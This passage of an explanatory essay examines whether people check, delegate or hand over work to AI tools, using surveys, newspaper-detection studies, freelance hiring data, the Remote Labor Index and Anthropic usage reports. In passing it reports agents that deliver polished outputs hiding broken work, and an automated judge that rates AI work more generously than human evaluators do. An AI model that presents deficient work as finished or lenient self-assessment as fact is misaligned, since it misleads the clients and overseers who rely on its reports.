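Some people didn't check the answers because they used the tools only for entertainment. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they used to save time, or trusted the answers because the tool "has access to the entire internet". A few had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool.

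Other surveys give very different results. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, conducted in December 2024 and early January 2025. Among the 187 who used tools like ChatGPT, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. But the paper also cites a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. It also cites the consulting firm EY's *AI Sentiment Index* (2025), which found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI output, including 27% of users in Germany.

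| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | US public | Checking at least sometimes | 75% |
| Kelley and colleagues | US public | Always checking | 13% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Users in German-speaking countries | Always verifying | 38% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Users in German-speaking countries | Verifying selectively | 51% |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | Employees worldwide | Relying on output without checking its accuracy | 66% |
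| EY | Users in Germany | Verifying regularly | 27% |

Much of the disagreement could come from the wording. If the clerk used ChatGPT twenty times a week and checked five of the answers, she would count towards the 75% who check, the 51% who check selectively and the 66% who rely on output without checking it, but not towards the 27% who check regularly. This assumes that the 66% includes people who skip the check only some of the time. If it means people who never check, the KPMG result conflicts with the other two surveys.

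The surveys also sampled different people. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of their participants were students, who have been warned about made-up sources more often than most people. That may partly explain why 38% of the participants always verify, compared with 13% in the American sample. The contrast with KPMG's employees is harder to explain by who was surveyed. Respondents in both smaller surveys said they were more likely to check output meant for work, so a survey of employees should, if anything, find more checking than a survey of the public.

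All these figures are self-reports. Some of Ryser's participants said they always verify output, but said elsewhere in the questionnaire that they accept ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. The questionnaire also included an example of a hallucination, a plausible but false output. This alarmed several people who had never heard of the problem, and it may have made careful answers more likely. Kelley and colleagues make a related point about *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of knowledge workers. The workers described verifying output against cited or independent sources, but in response to "cognitive priming", meaning that something in the survey had first made them think about the subject. They also named obstacles to thinking critically at work, such as lack of time.

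The surveys suggest that most users check some of the time and that probably only a minority check everything. The number of outputs that go unchecked is unknown because the surveys count people rather than outputs. For example, someone who checks one answer in twenty and someone who checks nineteen are both counted as checking "at least sometimes".

### Machine-written text in the newspaper

Studies of published text don't have to rely on self-reports, since anyone can examine the finished article. News is a useful case because newspapers traditionally have editors who review articles before publication. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a program that estimates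 whether a text is machine-written.

Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked machine-written and others human. The combined share was about 9% overall, 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather articles had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%.

False alarms can't account for much of this. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 news articles, but it flagged about 17,000. Two of the study's co-authors also wrote Pangram's technical report, but independent researchers found a similarly low false alarm rate of 0.08%. In a sample of the articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 98% of those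 Pangram labeled human but to only 78% of those it labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues suspect that the two programs treat mixed text differently.

A reporter may write an article and have ChatGPT polish parts of it, or may generate an article with AI and rewrite parts by hand. Either article could be labeled mixed, and Russell and colleagues say they can't infer what the AI did in these articles. They cite a survey in which over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and only about a third used it to generate text, so reporters probably wrote some of the mixed articles themselves and used AI to polish them.

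The detector also cannot show whether an editor read the article, since a careful reading that finds nothing to correct leaves the words unchanged. An editor who rewrites the opening may turn an AI-generated article into a mixed one without checking any facts. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Occasional guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Someone at the paper presumably read these before publication, but the detector still found machine-written passages in them.

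The site *Argonaut* is at the other extreme. Russell and colleagues found only AI-generated articles there, published under the names of invented reporters, and could find no information about any staff. Perhaps no one read the articles before publication, but the evidence for that is the lack of staff information rather than the detector's results.

Errors in the published text give a better indication of how well it was reviewed. Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones, including fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events. An editor may have read those 41 AI-generated articles too quickly, or no one may have read them before publication. The count excludes errors that editors caught. Small papers are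 also over-represented among the articles labelled AI-generated and may have fewer people to check their text, so AI use may not explain the whole difference.

Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two prohibited it. One of the policies that allowed it requires journalists to verify AI-generated content before using it in their reporting, but the policy doesn't show whether they do. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write. With those and the newsroom's saved revisions, a researcher could at least see who changed what between the first draft and the published article.

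## Do clients still hire professionals when they could use the tools themselves?

The promoter of the jazz venue can generate a poster herself or pay a designer, who may well use the same image generator. If she keeps paying, the designer presumably gives her something she can't get from the tool or doesn't want to spend an evening getting. If she stops, she shows that she can do without the designer, but not that the work can be done without a person, because she now picks and checks the pictures herself.

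Hiring figures cover only paid intermediaries, but unlike surveys, they show what clients spend money on. Most of the figures come from websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that researchers use these sites because ordinary employment statistics might miss the early effects of AI, since employment contracts are rigid and bundle many tasks together. A client on Upwork, by contrast, can hire someone for a single logo and stop hiring the next week.

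### The first months after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, examined the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. Their method, called difference-in-differences, rests on a simple subtraction:

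effect = (writers after − writers before) − (others after − others before)

If writers' jobs fell by 5% after ChatGPT came out and everyone else's fell by 3%, the method attributes the two-point difference to ChatGPT. This works only if jobs in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, as they roughly had before the release.

Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. The chance that a writer started a new job in a given month dropped by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level. Freelancers in design, image editing and art saw almost the same declines after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Most people in the sample used Upwork for occasional work, and their earnings there averaged around $200 a month, so a 5.2% loss is about $10.

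In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a much larger effect on another measure, the number of job posts on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that depend more on manual skills. In a 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues also reported a 17% fall in posts for image work after image generators arrived.

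The 2% and 21% figures are more compatible than they look. Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023, so their data exclude anyone who had closed their account by then. If some writers leave, those who stay can keep most of their jobs even while the total shrinks. Demirci and colleagues counted posts, and a client can post a job and hire nobody. The comparison groups also differed. Some of the freelancers whom Hui and colleagues treated as less affected probably lost work to ChatGPT too, which would make the measured effect on writers too small.

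The jobs that remained were a little more demanding. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, Demirci and colleagues found that the number of skills requested per post in the affected categories rose by 2.18% and clients' budgets rose by 5.71%, as would be expected if the simplest and cheapest jobs disappeared first. But each post attracted 8.57% more applications, so the better-paid jobs were harder to get.

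Hui and colleagues found no sign that the best freelancers escaped the decline, whether judged by past earnings, success rates, hourly rates or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. If anything, the more successful freelancers lost more, although many of these estimates are statistically weak. Strong freelancers may have lost out because they kept their prices up while a cheap substitute appeared, or because weaker competitors gained more from using ChatGPT themselves. The Oxford Internet Institute reports a similar pattern in writing and translation, where demand fell most for experienced workers, but in coding, clients cut back on novices and looked for experience. It also reports that total demand for freelancers rose after ChatGPT's launch, with demand for work on chatbots and language processing almost tripling.

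None of these researchers could observe what clients did instead of hiring a freelancer. Hui and colleagues also concede that they can't distinguish between clients who stopped hiring and freelancers who stopped offering their services. The results are now dated, since they cover the months when ChatGPT was new and image generators still often drew hands incorrectly.

### Clients in 2025 and 2026

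Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA have followed the freelance market for the longest period. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises their working paper, which covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang scored each job category's exposure to AI, roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could help finish in at most half the time without loss of quality. They then compared more exposed and less exposed categories before and after ChatGPT's release.

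Demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%. After more than three years of improving models, most of the hiring was still there.

Clients' choice of freelancer changed more clearly. Siddiq and Zhang measured how well a freelancer's self-description, credentials, ratings and price predicted demand for their work. In the most exposed categories, the first three together lost about 7.8% of their predictive power, and about 10.1% by the final year, while price became slightly more predictive. Cheaper freelancers won 3.2% more contracts than expected from earlier trends, and 7.9% more from mid-2025 to early 2026.

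Clients had probably come to regard the freelancers as interchangeable, or thought the tool would make up for any differences between them. If everyone has ChatGPT write their profile, profiles also sound alike and clients learn less from them. That could explain part of this, but reputation lost about as much predictive power as self-description did, and clients write the ratings themselves. Siddiq and Zhang had no data on job posts or freelancers' proposals, so they couldn't see whether clients had also begun to ask for simpler work.

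| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Monthly jobs per writer, to April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | −2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Monthly earnings per writer, to April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for writing and coding jobs, first eight months | Posts for manual-intensive jobs | −21% |
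| Siddiq and Zhang, via SmarterArticles | Demand in exposed categories, to March 2026 | Less exposed categories | about −7% |

The platforms' own figures are more positive. Upwork (2026) announced in July that contracts for generative AI and creative production had grown by 90% in a year, although earnings per contract fell by 13%, which would mean that clients spent about 65% more on such work. Contracts in which experts used AI within an established profession grew by 72%, and earnings there rose by 22%. These clients hired professionals even though they could have used the tools themselves. However, Upwork profits from the impression that freelancing is thriving, and it gave growth rates without the size of each category, so some of the growth may have been from a very small base.

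Fiverr seems to have kept its bigger customers and lost many small ones. CNews' *Генеративный ИИ разорвал фриланс надвое* (2026), a Russian report on an analysis by the training company Zerocoder, puts Fiverr's active buyers at 3.1 million in 2025, down from a peak of 4.2 million in 2021–2022. Spending per buyer was $342 in 2025, twice the 2019 figure. Zerocoder takes this as a sign that clients now either use AI almost for free or pay for expertise it can't supply, with little demand in between. The end of the pandemic boom in online work and several years of inflation probably also contributed to these changes.

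Outside the platforms, some companies have dropped contractors. Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Nine of the companies had cut back on outside contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer service staff. One financial firm had let go of well over a hundred contractors abroad. The economists' report describes the affected work as tasks that a company can easily specify and hand over, such as reading a contract. A job that could go to a contractor overseas could also go to an AI. The companies aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how common these cuts are.

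### Translation

Translation had the highest exposure score of any category on Upwork, at 0.8. A translator's job can also change completely without a change in job title.

Instead of translating a text from scratch, a post-editor checks a machine translation against the original and corrects it. Light post-editing aims for a text that is accurate and understandable, while full post-editing aims for one that reads as if a person had written it. The errors are also of a different kind from those in human translation. Any reader can spot a tired translator's clumsy sentence, but a machine may produce a fluent sentence that leaves out the word "not", which only someone who looks at the original will notice.

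Suppose a jazz venue books a quartet from Lisbon. The promoter uses ChatGPT to translate the band's Portuguese emails into English. No translator loses work, because the promoter would never have paid for one to translate emails. She also uses ChatGPT to translate the short biography for the website, and a translator may have lost an hour's work as a result. The contract has a cancellation clause that could cost the venue thousands, so she pays a professional translator, who uses machine translation and edits the result.

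A client who needs a translation might decide whether to hire a translator based on how serious a mistake would be and whether she could spot it herself. Machine translation is easiest to rely on when the reader only needs the gist. It is much harder to say how many texts now go out without a translator. The ChatGPT logs that Chatterji and colleagues studied include translation requests but don't show which of them replaced a paid job.

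The decline in translators' work began before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and others which found that Google's machine translation had already reduced translators' employment, especially for tasks with analytical elements. In the Oxford Internet Institute's figures, demand fell most for experienced writers and translators. Both findings count against the idea that machines take the routine texts and leave the difficult ones to people.

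Rates are harder to interpret than volume. Suppose an agency pays ten cents a word for translation and five for post-editing. A post-editor who works twice as fast earns the same per hour as before. If the machine's draft is poor and she works only a quarter faster, her hourly pay falls by more than a third. A lower price per word can therefore mean that the work got easier or that the worker is worse off. The average price can also fall without anyone cutting their rate if clients move to cheaper people, as Siddiq and Zhang found in the exposed categories generally.

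The platform counts also don't show how the work has changed. A client may post a job as "translation" and receive a machine translation that the freelancer has edited, whether or not the freelancer mentions it. Such a contract is evidence that the client still pays for a person, but hardly evidence of demand for translation by hand.

Live language work may be holding up better. TechIntelPro's *Upwork report AI skills and high value freelance work surge in 2025* reports that hiring for language tutoring and interpretation on Upwork grew by 162% in August 2025, driven by high-value work, which Upwork defined as contracts of at least $1,000. But Upwork compared most of August with the same days in July, and a single month's jump just before the school year is weak evidence of a trend.

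### Would a client accept the work?

Hiring data do not show whether the tool could have done the job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested this by giving AI agents real freelance projects and asking people to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built the test.

It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork who sold the researchers examples of their past work. The projects range from product design and architecture to video, audio and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

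An agent receives the brief and the files and returns its own version. Three evaluators compare this with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluation first used detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still deliver something unprofessional, so an overall judgment replaced them. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

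In the first round, in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. Many failures were crude. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete, such as a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and simple web graphics, so graphic designers had more reason to worry than architects.

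Scores have risen quickly since. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results for three newer models, less than a year after the first round:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. The agents now have up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises each draft until it has no more objections or the budget runs out. Even so, agents now succeed on about one project in six, up from one in 40 the previous autumn. Long projects aren't safer for professionals either, because the models' success rate did not fall as the number of hours a person needed went up.

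### What the judges leave out

The "reasonable client" is hypothetical. The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, paid nothing for the work and didn't have to use it afterwards. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work becomes more complex. Hopkins and colleagues' judges, for instance, disagreed more about landing pages once every model produced one that worked.

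The test also starts after some of the professional's work is done. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. Real clients often don't know what they want. The promoter may ask for "something moody", reject the first version, and only then realise that she wanted the saxophonist smaller. A designer is paid partly to draw this out of her. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or interaction with the client, so that every agent would face the same self-contained task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined.

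But leaving out revision can also make the agents look worse than they would in use. A client who receives a corrupted file asks for another, and an agent that delivered an eight-second video might produce an eight-minute one after a single complaint. The automation rate measures how often a client could accept the agent's first delivery with nobody in between, which is more than most clients demand of a freelancer.

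The test provides little evidence about freelancers who use an agent, because it compares an agent working alone with a finished professional product. If an agent makes a nearly acceptable poster that a designer can fix in twenty minutes, the project counts as a failure for the AI, even though the agent has saved her most of the time the job used to take.

### Paying for a human maker

Some clients may want a person to have made the work even if a machine could make it equally well. To test this, an experimenter can show the same picture to two groups, tell one that a painter made it and the other that a program did, and ask how much they would pay. Any difference in price comes from the label. Asking people to bid with their own money is a better test, because they can praise human artists in a questionnaire without spending anything. The survey that Scientific American reported, in which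 people wanted AI to help artists rather than replace them, measured opinions that respondents didn't have to back with money.

The Remote Labor Index can't substitute for such an experiment. Its evaluators knew which version the professional had made, because they used it as their reference. This could have biased them against the machine's version, although an unbiased evaluator would also reject an empty file. Noy and Zhang's graders worked blind, so they could judge the writing, but the study can't show how much a label would have changed their grades.

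Actual purchases offer only indirect evidence of how clients feel about machine involvement. Upwork reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. If clients generally disliked machine involvement, they would probably pay less for it. But people who do AI work may have scarcer skills and take on harder jobs, and a company that wants a customer service chatbot is in a different position from someone buying a portrait. Clients who hire any freelancer have also already chosen a person over using a tool alone, so the sample leaves out those who were happy with the tool.

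The shift towards cheaper freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's data suggests that, at least in writing and translation, many clients pay for a usable result and care less than they used to about who produced it, though art buyers may feel differently.

### Hired to make or hired to check

Falling demand for writers is poor evidence of falling demand for checkers. A company that stops using a copywriter may still want someone to read the text before it goes out. That work will appear in freelance statistics if the company hires another freelancer to do it, but not if an employee spends an extra ten minutes on it.

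There are some signs that clients buy checking separately. TechIntelPro reports that fact-checking ranked eighth among the AI-related skills that clients hired for on Upwork in August 2025, just behind two kinds of data labelling. The ranking doesn't show how many people they hired. CNews reports 109% growth in 2025 for a group of skills that includes turning a machine draft into a finished product. The group also includes setting up models and preparing data, which are part of making and maintaining the tools, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from editing.

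Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that clients' AI agents had begun posting jobs for tasks they couldn't complete, so far without much success. A person hired this way would fill in a missing piece of the work but might not be asked whether the rest is right.

Clients can also be unwilling to pay for checking because they don't realize they need it. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model underneath was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to find out, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have known that she needed a checker. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which rated 17.9%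 of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

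## Do people hand over more as they gain experience and the tools improve?

A client who uses an AI tool instead of hiring a freelancer may read every draft in the first month but forward them unread a year later, because the tool has improved or she has got used to it. The argument that people will stay involved assumes that this mostly doesn't happen.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, publishes one of the few long-running datasets that can help test this assumption. Its Economic Index compares samples of Claude conversations going back to January 2025.

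### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic has Claude sort each conversation into one of five types, then groups the types into automation and augmentation. In automation, Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or gets feedback. A bank clerk who has to send a refusal letter could use Claude in any of the five ways.

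| Type | Class | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Asks for a letter and takes the first version |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Asks for a letter, then for a milder opening |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through the letter with Claude |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks what a refusal letter should contain |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for comments on a letter she wrote herself |

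People can therefore still be involved in use classed as automation. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That user has read a version, decided it needed changing and said how. A clerk who copies a letter from a directive chat into a word processor and rewrites half of it also counts under automation, because the rewriting happens outside the chat.

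Augmentation also doesn't mean that anybody checked the output. Someone who asks Claude to explain a clause in a contract may believe the explanation without checking it. In a validation conversation, Claude checks the person's work, and the person may accept its comments without testing them.

### Back and forth in the chat window

Anthropic's January 2026 report covers the first three samples below. The August totals are calculated from the changes it gives between August and November.

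| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The January 2025 figures are close to those the company's spokesperson gave Axios as evidence of humans in the loop. Seven months later, automation had overtaken augmentation, and Anthropic suggested that better models and more experienced users might explain the change. By November, much of it had reversed. Anthropic thinks new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still sees a longer trend towards automation, since directive conversations remained more common than in January.

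Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026 because of small increases in validation and learning, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report. People who ask for comments on their own text or for an explanation aren't reworking a draft by Claude, so the rise is little evidence that users had begun to edit more. By a separate measure, users gave Claude slightly more autonomy in their conversations in the same months.

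Much of the movement may come from changes in who used the chat and for what. Anthropic found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations between November and February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Programmers were also moving their work from the chat to Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. If the people who delegate most leave the chat, human involvement can look stable in the chat data even while Claude users as a whole hand over more.

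The overall share of automated sessions could change because the mix of users changes, even if no individual changes their habits. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June report, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men after Anthropic accounted for occupation. That gap is larger than the whole fall in automation between August and November 2025. Women made up only 12% of the survey sample, so the overall share could change noticeably if more women started using Claude.

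The June report is the latest in the series, and Anthropic's overview page lists its last update as June 26, 2026. With this report, Anthropic switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling.

### The interface for businesses

Companies can connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API). A bank's program could send an applicant's details and get back a finished letter without anyone typing a prompt. Automation dominated this traffic in November 2025. Anthropic reports that automation's share "decreased sharply" in February 2026, but doesn't explain why in the main text of its report.

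Businesses may not have put people back into their processes, although that would be the simplest reading. The report also describes API work as far more likely than chat to be directive, with less need for a human in the loop. Two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was market monitoring and trading, where Claude watches prices and proposes investments.

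The fall in automation seems more likely to reflect a change in what the sample contained. Claude Code had come to make up a large part of the API traffic. It splits one piece of work into many small calls, and Anthropic's software labels each call separately. A call from the middle of a programmer's session may look like collaboration, or may not fit any of the five types. If many calls fit none of the types, that would also explain why automation fell sharply while API augmentation rose only slightly, as Anthropic describes it. This is an inference from the report's description of the traffic. Either way, the lower automation share in February is weak evidence that more people were reviewing what Claude produced for businesses.

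### Longtime users of the chat

The March report also compares newer users with people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier. The more experienced group had considerably fewer directive conversations and was more likely to refine a piece of work with Claude over several rounds. Anthropic treats this as evidence against its suggestion, made a year earlier, that experienced users might automate more.

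The longtime users' conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, so a polished wrong answer could count as a success.

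These are different people, though, not the same people over time. Those who found Claude useless had stopped using it by the time of the comparison, and early users may have been more technical from the start. Some longtime users were probably using Claude Code for tasks they wanted to hand over entirely and keeping the chat for work they preferred to discuss.

### The same task in another product

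The choice of product can matter more than the user's experience. Conversations that produced a blog post or article had a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, while Claude Code sessions that produced one had a median of one human prompt. In at least half of these Claude Code sessions, then, the user sent no second instruction to correct the draft.

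Suppose the promoter of the jazz venue wants to announce the autumn season. In the chat, she asks for a draft, objects to its tone, pastes in the dates she forgot, and asks for a shorter ending. With Claude Code, she can give the agent a folder containing the booking list and last year's announcement, and find a finished text there a few minutes later. The log would look the same whether she read that text three times before publishing it or never opened it.

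To see whether this holds more widely, Anthropic had Claude rate how much it had been left to decide in each conversation, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations scored lowest, since the source text or the numbers largely determine the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored high because there are many possible versions to choose from. Claude Code had the higher rating for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and its average across all conversations was 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that gap came from users delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they made.

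Better models don't explain the gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a less capable class. The users may also differ, since someone comfortable with a programmer's tool may be more willing to let it work alone.

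So people can hand over much more when a product stops requiring them to take part in each step, even if the model hasn't improved. This makes predictions based on early habits less reliable. Many chat users may have given a second instruction only because the chat stopped and waited for one, just as Midjourney's users chose a picture because they were shown a grid of four.

In the chat and Cowork, better-paid work still involved more input from users, along with more output from Claude. Anthropic matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does the task. For the best-paid third of occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns as for the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. Users may have spent some of the extra turns fixing failures, because Claude succeeds less often on complex tasks.

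### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so the user is in the loop. A user who switches on full automatic approval is at most on the loop, able to stop the agent by pressing a key.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how automatic approval and interruptions varied with users' experience between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

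Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also allows for other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people finding a setting they wanted from the start.

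The experienced users were unusual. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code for only a few weeks are counted among the newcomers but not the experts. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore doesn't show how the average user changes.

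More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program. The figures also leave out refusals of permission, the other way to stop an agent. New users may have refused many actions that experienced users never saw.

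The agent itself prompts some of the human involvement. As tasks became more complex, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. These questions give a person a chance to change the outcome, but the model determines when they appear, and none appears if it is confidently wrong.

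### Longer runs and fewer interventions

The same study found that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this to mean that its staff gave the agent more freedom and got better results. The data can't show how much of the fall in interventions came from the model, from better instructions or from a change in the work.

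Among customers, only the longest turns changed much in length. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds throughout. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that trust and more ambitious projects contributed, along with better models.

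In API data, human involvement was lower on more complex tasks. Of agents' individual actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, 87% had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from experienced users. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A message that a program had passed on for analysis could look like instructions from a person.

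### Deciding what and deciding how

Counting approvals doesn't show who determined the result, because an approval can be for a trivial step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Software listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

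On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. They typically gave about four prompts per session, and each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Four such prompts would produce 9,600 words, or nearly 40 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. In about 2% of sessions, the average number of actions per prompt was more than 100.

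People can hand over execution without losing control. A jazz promoter who commissions a poster leaves the choice of software and layers to the designer, but she stays in control as long as she can recognise a bad poster and send it back. The risk is greater if she can't recognise a bad poster, or if a detail of execution matters. In a program that assesses loan applications, for example, the treatment of a missing payslip could look like a technical detail but determine who is refused. The percentages give every decision the same weight, so a user could make 70% of the planning decisions and still leave the most important one to the agent.

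The study's findings on expertise support the more favourable view. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, judging by the precision of their instructions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, while an expert's led to twelve and produced five times as much text. Experts thus handed over more per instruction without getting worse results. Of the novice sessions, 15% reached "verified success", compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of other users.

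Expertise here means knowledge of the subject rather than practice with the tool. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce and notices when it gets a case wrong, while a programmer using an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. People who have used Claude Code for a year may therefore have grown used to delegating without becoming better at judging the output.

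"Verified success" is also a limited standard. It requires evidence from the session, such as passed tests, saved code that matches the request, or a user confirming that the result is what they wanted. Anthropic could not observe whether the program later failed or whether anyone used it.

The shift to supervision may also be easier in software than elsewhere. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take nearly as much expertise as producing it. People are increasingly using Claude Code for work that is harder to test, such as writing, where software tests can't catch a wrong name. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing faulty code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

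### A company measures its own product

Anthropic sells Claude Code, holds the records and uses Claude to classify them. In its February study, it advised against rules that require people to approve every action, a conclusion that suits a seller of agents. It argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue independently supports part of this argument. But evidence that experienced customers prefer not to approve each step doesn't show that they catch as many mistakes that way.

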